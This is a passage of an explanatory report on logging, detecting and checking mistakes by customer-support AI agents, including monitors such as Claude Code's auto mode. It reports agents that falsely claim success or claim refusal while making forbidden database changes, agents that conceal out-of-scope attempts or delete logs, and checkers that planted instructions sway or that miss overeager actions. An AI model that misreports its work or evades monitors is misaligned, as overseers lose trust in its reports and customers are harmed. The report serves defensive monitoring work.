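Storing everything can be very expensive at the largest scale, and the cost depends heavily on the number of runs. Wu and colleagues cite 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of trace data a day for Alibaba's shopping platform (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractical to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its clients, but they do not estimate the cost.

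The support company would need only modest storage. If the short record of an action takes 2 kilobytes, 20,000 actions a day need 40 megabytes, or about 15 gigabytes a year. If the text of each model call takes 100 kilobytes, 20,000 calls a day need 2 gigabytes, or 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Searching and protecting the data costs extra, but at this scale the company has little reason to discard any record of a change.

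Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies learn from network security, where engineers may record one data packet in a thousand. Such a sample can reveal unusual traffic, and nobody has to repair each packet afterwards. The support company, however, must be able to find each customer it has harmed, so it should sample its reasoning logs before its record of changes.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what a company keeps. A full trace may contain a customer's address, bank details and remarks about their health. *Redaction*, which means removing or masking such details before storage, works well for details unrelated to the action, such as a card number that a customer pasted into a message about a parcel. But if the company masks the old address, staff can no longer restore it from the trace. Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to record that an agent used a tool, without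 the exact inputs. That would protect customers' privacy, but staff couldn't see from the record that the agent had changed the wrong Maria Jensen's account.

Storing content separately lets the company keep the details while limiting who sees them. Engineers who maintain the system need times, errors and versions, while only case reviewers need messages and addresses. The company should also record who opens the content. Chan warns that whoever collects information about agents could use it for excessive surveillance of the agents' users. A support company could similarly misuse its traces to profile customers.

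The *retention period*, or how long the company keeps a record, should cover the undo window and the time needed to find and repair related errors. If staff can recover a deleted record for 30 days, deleting the trace after seven days gives them too little time. After the window closes, the company can delete the message text and old values and keep less sensitive fields, such as the agent's version and how the run ended. It may need to keep some content longer to deal with complaints.

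Even a company that keeps all its own records may not have the whole record. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that different companies hold different parts of it and don't share them. In the support example, the model's provider may have the model calls, while the delivery firm knows whether the parcel has left. The support company can ask the delivery firm about the exact parcel if it attaches a run identifier to each request it sends, and if the firm stores the identifier and has agreed to answer.

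The 2024 proposal that Chan summarises also includes *agent identifiers*, which show other parties that they are dealing with an agent. In his example, the company running an agent sends a bank a unique identifier with a transaction, possibly with information about the security standards the agent meets. The bank could then trace a suspicious payment to a particular agent. The proposal is harder to apply when people run agents on their own computers, because there is no intermediary company to attach the identifier or keep the log.

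### Protecting the record from the agent

An agent must not be able to alter its own record. An agent with permission to free disk space might delete old logs without meaning to hide anything. An outsider might also trick an agent into erasing evidence of an attack. In either case, a reviewer could mistake the missing records for a lack of activity. Bouke notes that when agents conceal out-of-scope attempts, estimates of how often those attempts occur are too low.

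The software around the model should therefore write the record and send it to storage outside the agent's sandbox. The software's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Few employees should be able to delete entries, since someone responsible for a mistake may want to hide it.

A company can detect altered records with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a record's content. Changing even one character produces a different code. Traccia, a product that Naik and colleagues make and describe in their paper, adds hashes to its traces. The company has to store the codes somewhere the agent can't reach, or an agent that altered a record could replace its code with a matching one. A hash also can't show whether an entry was true or whether an action is missing. To find missing actions, the company can compare totals. If the customer database counts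 20,000 changes by agents in a day and the traces contain only 19,940, 60 changes are missing from the traces.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk systems, which include many systems used for hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness. Naik and colleagues list Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) among the provisions their product is meant to help companies meet. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is on the market and in use. The article lists minimum contents for these records only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

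Articles 19 and 26 require *providers* and *deployers*, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers develop a system or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name, while deployers use a system in their work. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

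These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

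The support company's agents probably don't count as high-risk while they only change addresses, tariffs and delivery dates. They could become high-risk if they began assessing customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments. Even then, a log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without containing a customer's old address, because the article doesn't explicitly require logs to include the values staff would need for a repair.

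## Signals that an action has gone wrong

No one can read all 20,000 changes that the support company records each day, so reviewers need a way to find the ones most likely to be wrong. A *signal* is any observable evidence that an action was wrong, such as an error message, a repeated credit or an angry email.

Suppose 40 of a company's 4,000 daily agent runs contain a mistake. A warning appears in 30 of those 40 runs and in 60 of the other 3,960. A run picked at random has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, while a run with the warning has a 33% chance (30 out of 90). The warning is useful even though most of its alarms are false and it misses 10 of the runs with mistakes.

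A warning is a useful signal only if it appears more often in faulty runs than in correct ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) introduced single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk and asked language models which runs were faulty. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the correct ones. A larger model saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, which can be the same for a proper refund and one that skips the required eligibility check. On four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. A company should therefore test every warning on correct runs as well as faulty ones.

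| Signal | What it catches | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error or refused permission | Outages, invalid requests, attempts to exceed a limit | During the action | Wrong changes that the system accepts |
| Action outside the task's scope | Changes to another customer's record, skipped steps | Before or just after the action | Wrong values in the right record |
| Unusual volume, repetition, duration or cost | Loops, duplicate credits, sudden jumps in refunds | Minutes to days, once there is enough activity to compare | Single mistakes in ordinary-looking runs |
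| State comparison | Unreported changes, and reported changes that never happened | Seconds after the run | Wrong changes that the rules allow, and effects outside the database |
| A model's judgement of the trace | Misread requests, missing consent | Seconds to minutes after the run | Mistakes that leave no evidence in the trace |
| Later reversal, correction or complaint | Mistakes that only a customer or colleague can recognise | Hours to months | Mistakes that nobody notices or that benefit the customer |
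| Interruption by the user | Misunderstandings that show in the conversation | During the run | Anything the user can't see |

### Errors, refusals and actions out of scope

Tool errors and refused permissions are the easiest signals to collect because the software already produces them. If an agent with a £20 limit tries to apply a £50 credit, the software refuses the request immediately and the credit never reaches the account. A single refusal usually means little. A jump in refusals after a model update is more worrying because it suggests that the agents no longer follow their limits.

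Standard monitoring works well for errors of this kind. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve language models, distinguishes loud failures, such as crashes and timeouts, from silent ones, in which the software returns a success code and a wrong result. Engineers fix loud failures because alerts draw attention to them. Silent failures, like the one in Maria Jensen's run, can persist for a long time.

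Some errors are explicit when they occur but are hidden by the time they reach the agent or the user. In the test environment that Khurdi used for AgentRelBench, a failed tool call reached the agent as an empty result, and only the log contained the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a worse case in a personal-assistant system. A bug saved a web error page where the system expected data, and a language model then wrote a report about an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and sent it to the user.

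An action is out of scope if it goes beyond what the task calls for, even when the agent has permission to take it. A simple rule can check whether the account in the tool call belongs to the customer who wrote in. In Maria Jensen's run, that rule would flag the first change.

Rules can also check whether the agent had grounds for an action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts a consequential action as supported only if the agent has established every required piece of evidence before taking it. For a tariff change at the support company, the required evidence might be a recorded consent. The rule would then flag a change made a minute before the consent was recorded.

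Such rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four kinds but none of two other kinds: fetching the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and adding an invented promise to the reply. A stricter rule about the sequence of steps caught all 50 of the repeated fetches, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, because an agent can take steps in a different sequence and still handle a case properly.

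### Unusual volume, repetition, duration and cost

Counting actions is the obvious way to catch mistakes in which each action looks fine on its own, such as a second £20 credit on the same account within a minute. Counts are much less useful for catching isolated mistakes. If agents change 4,000 addresses a day and put 40 of them on the wrong account, the daily total is the same as if every change had been correct.

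Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models find faults from *telemetry*, the data that software records about its own operation. They ran five applications, each with several cooperating agents, and introduced ten kinds of fault, such as broken tools, long delays and altered tool results. They collected 250 faulty traces and 25 fault-free ones. Five language models then read the traces one at a time and ranked the most likely faults. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

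The results depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models had the right answer among their top three in 23 to 25 of 25 traces. They did so in only 0 to 11 traces when a tool took 15 seconds too long, and in 2 to 12 when an agent made the same call at least three times. Both of these faults are visible in the trace, so a timer or a counter would probably detect them better than the models did, though the researchers left that comparison to later work. The models caught at most one in 25 cases of *guardrail bypass*, in which a safety check passes a request that it should block, because a false approval looks exactly like a real one in the trace.

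The models also had difficulty locating faults. They named the right component first in 20% to 31% of the traces that contained a fault, and got both the component and the kind of fault right in 8% to 22%. The researchers gave some models a fault-free run of the same request for comparison. One of them, Qwen3-14B, improved by 55 percentage points on oversized responses and by 35 on slow tools. None improved on guardrail bypasses. A company rarely has such a run, but it can record each tool's normal duration and output size. Zhang and colleagues studied only faults they introduced into the agents' surroundings, so their figures may not apply to mistakes by the agents themselves, such as picking the wrong customer.

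Unusual patterns also take time to appear. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) measured agents at every step of 2,823 live runs. With the same limit on false alarms, the detection rate was 0.38 in one group of runs and 0.57 in another. The paper attributes the gap to how long the runs continued after the fault, typically four steps in the first group and eight in the second. Over equal lengths, the rates were almost the same. The support company's runs have only five actions each, so a run will often end before a pattern appears, and counts across many runs will be more useful to the company.

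### Comparing the database with the agent's account

*State comparison* means checking what changed in the affected system instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent told the customer that the job was done. For example, an agent might say that a refund was on its way when the database contained no refund.

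These false claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may have discouraged false claims, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani doesn't treat the comparison as proof.

Requiring the agent to check its own work reduces false claims of success. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that produced computer-aided designs in a single pass claimed success for a usable but wrong design in 22 of 156 attempts. When they had to measure the design before making any claim, the number fell to 5. The company would still need a check that doesn't depend on the agent.

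AgentRelBench, which Khurdi published in August 2026, is a test based entirely on state comparison. Nine models from six families carried out 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks in 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh copy of the same database. When the agent finished, a program compared every row with the starting copy, ignoring fields that always vary, such as timestamps. Each task came with a list of the changes it required, and any other change counted as damage. No language model was used in the measurement, so the agent's messages could not influence the result.

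One task asked the agent to reopen an incident and advance a change that a board had not approved. Every model family did damage on this task. Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused, so anyone who read only the transcripts would have counted those runs as correct refusals.

Khurdi first expected false refusals to be common among agents and set a test for this before running the models reserved for confirmation, but the results failed the test. On the same task, gpt-oss-120b did damage in 12 runs and never claimed to have refused, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false claim in one of its four damaging runs. The problem therefore seems specific to one model family, but a company can't tell from transcripts alone whether its own model makes false refusals.

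A check of the database can also miss damage if it covers too few fields. The test environment's checker looked at whether the incident was open again and whether the status of the unapproved change was still the same. In 21 of the 58 damaging runs on this task, the agent left the status alone but altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan, and the checker scored all 21 as successes. The support company should therefore compare the whole account before and after a run, not only the address the agent meant to change.

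### Damage that appears in some runs and not in others

No model in AgentRelBench caused damage on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 out of 16 runs. Khurdi used four of the models, the development pool, while designing the tasks. In that pool, 13 model-task pairs caused damage at least once, but on average in only about a fifth of their runs, so a single run of one of those pairs would have shown no damage about 80% of the time.

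More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. The smallest model did damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and the most capable, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on one. Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of its 32 runs of that task. At that rate, a tester needs about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The models also differed in their makers and training, so the trend doesn't establish that capability itself reduces damage.

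The 80% figure has several weaknesses. Khurdi held back three other models to confirm the results, and their miss rate was 57.5%. Only five pairs in this held-out pool produced damage, which was too few to confirm a rate and below the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. The results for the two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were exploratory under the original plan. Khurdi also used a single simulated environment and wrote the tasks so that damage would occur in only some runs, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work. It still shows how easily a single test can miss an intermittent fault, which is a good reason to compare states after every live run.

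Comparing an agent's changes with a list of permitted ones is harder in a live system than in a test. The support company can't write a list for each of its 4,000 daily requests, but it can write one for each tool. For example, an address change may alter only the address fields on the account of the customer who wrote in. Customers and staff also edit the same records, so each change needs a run identifier that shows which agent made it. The comparison also won't catch a wrong value in a permitted field. AgentRelBench has the same gap by design, since it counts an authorised but mistaken change as a failed task, not as damage.

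### A model's judgement of the trace

A language model can read the customer's message, the tool calls and the results, and judge whether they are consistent. This check can catch mistakes that are hard to write rules for, such as treating a question about a cheaper tariff as consent to switch.

How well a model detects faults depends greatly on what it is shown and what it is told to check. When Mohammadi gave the larger model the full trace and told it to check each step, it caught all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It was poor at checking the reply itself. Of the four invented promises Mohammadi used, the model caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A hundred correct runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty and the model caught them all, a rate that high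 would make about 40% of its flags false.

Advani found much weaker results for failures that agents produced on their own. The study measured performance with ROC-AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five language models, tested with several sets of instructions, never scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real successes. Giving them the full task specification made little difference. They tended to accept confident closing messages, which false claims of success usually contain.

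A simple statistical program that judged runs by their wording scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, it found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language model, and half of its flags were correct. However, it learned the vocabulary of particular tasks, and its score fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The language models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

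The two studies' results probably differ because Mohammadi introduced one clear fault at a time into an otherwise perfect run, and gave the model the procedure that the agent should have followed. Real failures can involve several small errors, or a step that looks reasonable unless the reader knows the right answer. A company that tests a model only on faults the company introduced itself will probably overestimate how many real mistakes the model catches.

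Letting the model query the database gives it better evidence, but doesn't guarantee that its verdict will match that evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model that checked a data migration and found that every requirement had passed. Its instructions included a claim that an expert had verified a failure, and the model followed that claim instead of its own findings. For the same reason, the support company shouldn't show a judging model the agent's claim of success before the model has checked the records.

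### How early a failure is visible

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 72 methods on what an auditor can tell before, during and after a run. The auditor sees only the agent's configuration before the run, the steps so far during it, and the whole trace afterwards.

| Stage | Question | Data | Score without skill | Range of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Does the agent have tools it doesn't need? | 1,187 configurations | 0.601 (F1) | 0.020 to 0.695 |
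| During | Will the run fail? | 376 coding runs (SWE-Gym) | 0.483 (ROC-AUC) | 0.534 to 0.818 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 660 customer-service runs (tau-bench) | 0.498 (ROC-AUC) | 0.541 to 0.645 |
| After | Did the run fail? | The same coding runs | 0.483 (ROC-AUC) | 0.319 to 0.850 |
| After | Did the run fail? | The same customer-service runs | 0.498 (ROC-AUC) | 0.490 to 0.665 |
| After | Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs (Who&When) | 0.119 (share right first time) | 0.048 to 0.452 |

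F1 combines the share of unneeded tools that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Flagging every tool already gives an F1 of 0.601, so the best method improves on that fairly little.

The early-warning scores for coding look much better, but run length explains most of them. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. A method that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 after the first quarter, and adding information about how the steps depended on each other did not clearly improve the score. The researchers also cut each run at a fixed fraction of its final length. A quarter of a short run is short, so the length of the cut portion gives information about the final length that a live monitor wouldn't have. These methods would probably do worse in real use.

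The customer-service runs are closer to the support company's work, and in those runs length was little help in detecting failures. No method reached 0.70, the score the researchers had set for a useful warning, at any point in the run. The company therefore can't expect to stop a bad run halfway through by using these methods. They relied mostly on a run's size and structure, so methods that compare the customer's message with the record might do better.

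GPT-5.5, the best method in the main comparison, picked the decisive step in only 45% of cases, even with a complete trace of a run known to have failed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in separate tests. A reviewer at the support company should therefore read all five actions in a flagged run, not just the one a model picks.

### What people notice

Customers and colleagues can recognise mistakes that no program has the information to find, but they often do so late. Wu examined 22 incidents over eight weeks in the personal-assistant system, all failures that went unnoticed for a time while the automatic indicators showed no problem. People looking at the system's output eventually caught about 70% of these failures. The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

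Wu runs the system and classified the incidents with help from an AI model, and the selection excludes failures that automatic checks caught at once. The 70% is therefore weak evidence about failures in general. The delays are more informative, since even 13 hours can be too long if a parcel leaves the same evening. Wu also found 67 checks that had tested nothing for months. A company can avoid this by occasionally planting a harmless error and checking that the alarm goes off.

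Complaints understate the number of mistakes and arrive late. Suppose the agents confuse two customers in 40 runs a day, and one in ten of these mistakes leads to a complaint a week later. When the four complaints about the first day arrive, the agents have already made the mistake in about 280 runs. Some mistakes produce almost no complaints. A customer who receives someone else's £20 credit, for example, has little reason to report it.

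Reversals and corrections can arrive sooner. If an employee restores an old address two days after an agent changed it, the company can link the correction to the run and treat it as a signal of a possible mistake, though the customer may have changed their mind. The company can also get complaints sooner by notifying the account holder whenever an agent changes an address. The wrong Maria Jensen could then object the same day, rather than after a parcel fails to arrive.

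The earliest human signal that an action has gone wrong is a user interrupting the agent. A programmer can watch the agent work, but a support customer sees only the conversation. The customer can object if the agent proposes the wrong delivery day, but not if it edits another account without mentioning it. Customers may also interrupt just because they remembered something else, so the company should read the message that follows before counting the interruption as a mistake by the agent.

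### Signals for reversible record changes

For record changes that staff can undo, the support company should rely mainly on scope rules and state comparison. Both can cover every run and give results within seconds, while an old address is still easy to restore. Tracking tool errors and repeated actions adds little expense. A model's judgement is worth the expense where the meaning of a message matters, as with consent to a new tariff. Complaints and corrections arrive too late to be the main protection, but they can reveal kinds of mistake that the other signals miss.

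Adding another signal helps only if it catches mistakes the others miss. When Advani combined the statistical program with the best language model, the ROC-AUC rose only from 0.834 to 0.855, partly because the two often agreed.

Small variations on Maria Jensen's run show why the company needs several signals. If the agent changes the wrong account, a scope rule catches the mismatch. If it picks the right account but enters 41 Mill Lane instead of 14, the scope rule passes the change, and a person or another check has to compare the address with her message. If it applies her £20 credit twice, a counter has to detect the repetition. And if the customer database links her email address to the other woman's account, every check that relies on the database will miss the mistake. The company will then probably learn of it only when one of the two women complains.

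## Automatic checks on every action

An automatic check can be a simple rule or a language model. A rule that compares two account numbers takes almost no computing power, so the support company can run it on all 20,000 daily changes. Other checks need a language model, such as judging whether a customer really agreed to a new tariff. Having a model reason at length about every change is slow and expensive, but a company can avoid most of that expense by checking in two stages.

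### Two-stage checking

In a two-stage design, a cheap check examines every action, and an expensive check examines only the actions that the cheap one flags. The average cost per action is

c₁ + s × c₂,

where *c₁* is the cost of the cheap check, *c₂* is the cost of the expensive one, and *s* is the share of actions that the cheap check flags. Suppose the two checks cost 0.1p and 1p, and the cheap one flags 8.5% of actions. Running the expensive check on everything would cost the support company £200 a day. With two stages, it pays £20 for the cheap check and £17 for the expensive one.

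The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions that a check flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of wrong actions that it doesn't flag. The first, less resource-intensive check needs a low miss rate because the second check examines only the actions that the first one flags. A high false-positive rate matters less at this stage because the second check can clear most of the acceptable actions.

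Anthropic has used the same method in its "constitutional classifiers", which screen its models' output for policy violations. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the classifiers once added 23% to computing costs. Running a light check on all traffic, and heavier analysis only on the risky share, reduced that to about 1%.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Auto mode applies two-stage checking to an agent's actions. Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026 describes how it handles each tool call:

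1. **Read-only tools run unchecked.** Users can add rules that exempt other tools, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the check.
2. **Edits to files inside the project run unchecked,** because version control can restore the old version.
3. **A fast filter examines everything else,** including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A language model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
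4. **The same model reasons about the flagged actions.** It receives the same text with a different final instruction, so the software can reuse most of the processing from the first stage.
5. **If the model still objects, Claude Code blocks the action** and tells the agent why. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

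The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't sway the checker toward a bad decision, and the results because they may contain text that an attacker planted. When Anthropic included both, the checker did worse on its tests. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

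This design would not catch the mistake in Maria Jensen's run. The checker would receive her message and a request to change the address on account 9025, but neither would show that her own account was 4471. The support company's software, rather than the agent, should therefore give the checker the customer's account number.

According to its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic has since given the checker facts of this kind: whether an upload would go to a public place, and whether a command could discard unsaved work. The company made some of these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, tested the checker with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the checker also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

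The stopping rule also needs changing for short runs. A support run has only five actions, so it will never reach 20 blocks. The company should also count blocks across runs, and pause the agents if, say, the hourly number triples after an update. The company may also have to turn on the check. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, but agents built with Anthropic's software kit start in Manual mode.

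### Auto mode's results

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False positives on real calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
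| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught, which is why the miss rate rose. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

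The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to five or six cases.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the way Anthropic collected the cases may also make the miss rate look too low. Each case entered the test set because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set omits overeager actions that nobody noticed. An action that looks innocent to people may well get past the checker too. If the set also included 52 unnoticed cases and the checker missed half of them, the overall miss rate would be 34%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the fast filter, which tends to make the results look better than they are. A random sample of the actions that the checker allowed would give a fairer estimate.

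An independent test found far more misses on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete, cancel or restart things, many of them vague about which ones. They placed forbidden targets, such as another user's job with a similar name, next to permitted ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe changes. Among the changes that the checking model examined, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made the requests ambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action was safe, and a person who rechecked 50 of the actions agreed with it on 44.

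The test also showed a weakness in letting project edits through unchecked. When the agent couldn't find the program for cancelling jobs or deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed those jobs or data instead. These edits made up 36.8% of all changes, and none of them reached the checking model. Version control can restore a list of jobs, but in a live system it can't bring back the hours of computing lost when a job stopped. The exemption makes sense for files that trigger nothing else. The support company's agents change live records, so it has no comparable edits to exempt.

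Even an imperfect check may be better than a person who approves nearly every prompt. For its August announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

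The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A plainly dangerous command is also easier for a model to recognise than an overeager one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Cursor's figures

Cursor's checking model can look for evidence before it decides whether to allow an action. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the safety of a command to run a script may depend on what the script contains, so the model can open the file first. They chose a small model to keep the wait short, but found that models that reasoned less were not always faster, because a model that didn't understand the case could take longer to reach a worse answer.

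For testing, they used 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own work, plus artificial cases of rare dangers such as reading passwords. They also ran the same case repeatedly. If the model allowed it six times and blocked it four, they took that as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

Cursor reports that its check blocks about 4% of checked actions and interrupts about 7% of chats. The 4% includes both harmless and dangerous actions, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, which is the share of harmless actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak give neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate, so Cursor's figures show how often the check intervenes but not how well it distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones.

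### How many blocks are right

Because dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions a check blocks can be safe even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose 100 of 100,000 checked actions are dangerous, and the check has auto mode's reported error rates.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless actions | about 400 | about 99,500 |

Only 83 of about 483 blocks are right, or 17%. (This has nothing to do with the 17% miss rate, which happens to be the same number.) In general, the share of blocks that are right is

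d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f],

where *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, 68% of the blocks would be right, even though the check itself was no better.

With the fast filter alone, the company would block 93 dangerous actions and about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through about 8,100 more of the harmless actions, but also about ten more of the dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if each of the ten can be undone, but not if any of them could destroy a customer's only records.

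The figure of 17 dangerous actions that pass is also an estimate, with a range of 9 to 30 based on the confidence interval above. A company that examines only the blocked actions will never find the dangerous ones that pass.

### Whether the checker shares the agent's blind spots

In auto mode, one Claude model checks the actions of another. Models from the same family learn from similar data, so they may misread a request in the same way, in which case the checker will approve the agent's mistake.

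Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that both get a case wrong:

P(both wrong) = ab + r√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)],

where *a* and *b* are the agent's and the checker's error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each would confuse two customers with the same name in 10% of such cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 in 10%, so that the checker catches nothing. The formula doesn't say how large the correlation really is. Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations for a checker from the same family assume that 90% of its misses have a cause it shares with the agent, a figure they chose rather than measured.

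Measurements show that models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

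Adding checkers therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine models' errors was 0.39, so their votes were worth only about 2.2 independent ones (9 / [1 + 8 × 0.39]). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that model family did not explain most of the loss. Some cases may be hard for every model. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to an old experiment in which 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification also failed together far more often than expected by chance.

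Other experiments suggest that a model can catch many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed code they had written that had proven security flaws, and recognised 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable. Since every piece was faulty, this doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag sound code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that Claude caught all five ordinary bugs in code written by its own model family. For bugs that required specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model, so using a reviewer from a different family didn't guarantee detection either.

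The conversation in which a model judges an action can matter more than who made the model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate actions they had just taken, then rate the same actions in a fresh conversation. The models were more lenient in the original conversation. In one experiment, models wrote unsafe code after reading planted instructions, and were five times as likely to approve it in the original conversation as in a fresh one. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that the code was its own made little difference. A company can avoid most of this bias by running the checker separately from the agent, as auto mode does.

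A checker from a different model family sometimes finds more errors, but it is hard to tell whether the difference in family is the reason. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

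*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reviewer's ability matters. Two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed and corrected them.

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work but made Claude's worse, so an outside reviewer can do harm if it is weaker than the writer. The reviewers rewrote the code instead of just allowing or blocking it. A bad checker in the support company would do harm differently, mostly by stopping correct changes.

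On this evidence, the support company shouldn't choose a weaker checker just because another company made it. It should use a capable model in a fresh conversation and test it on mistakes its own agents have made. Where a simple rule can make the check, it protects better against shared blind spots. For example, a program that compares account 4471 with account 9025 doesn't read Maria Jensen's message, so it can't misinterpret it.

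### Blocking before or flagging afterwards

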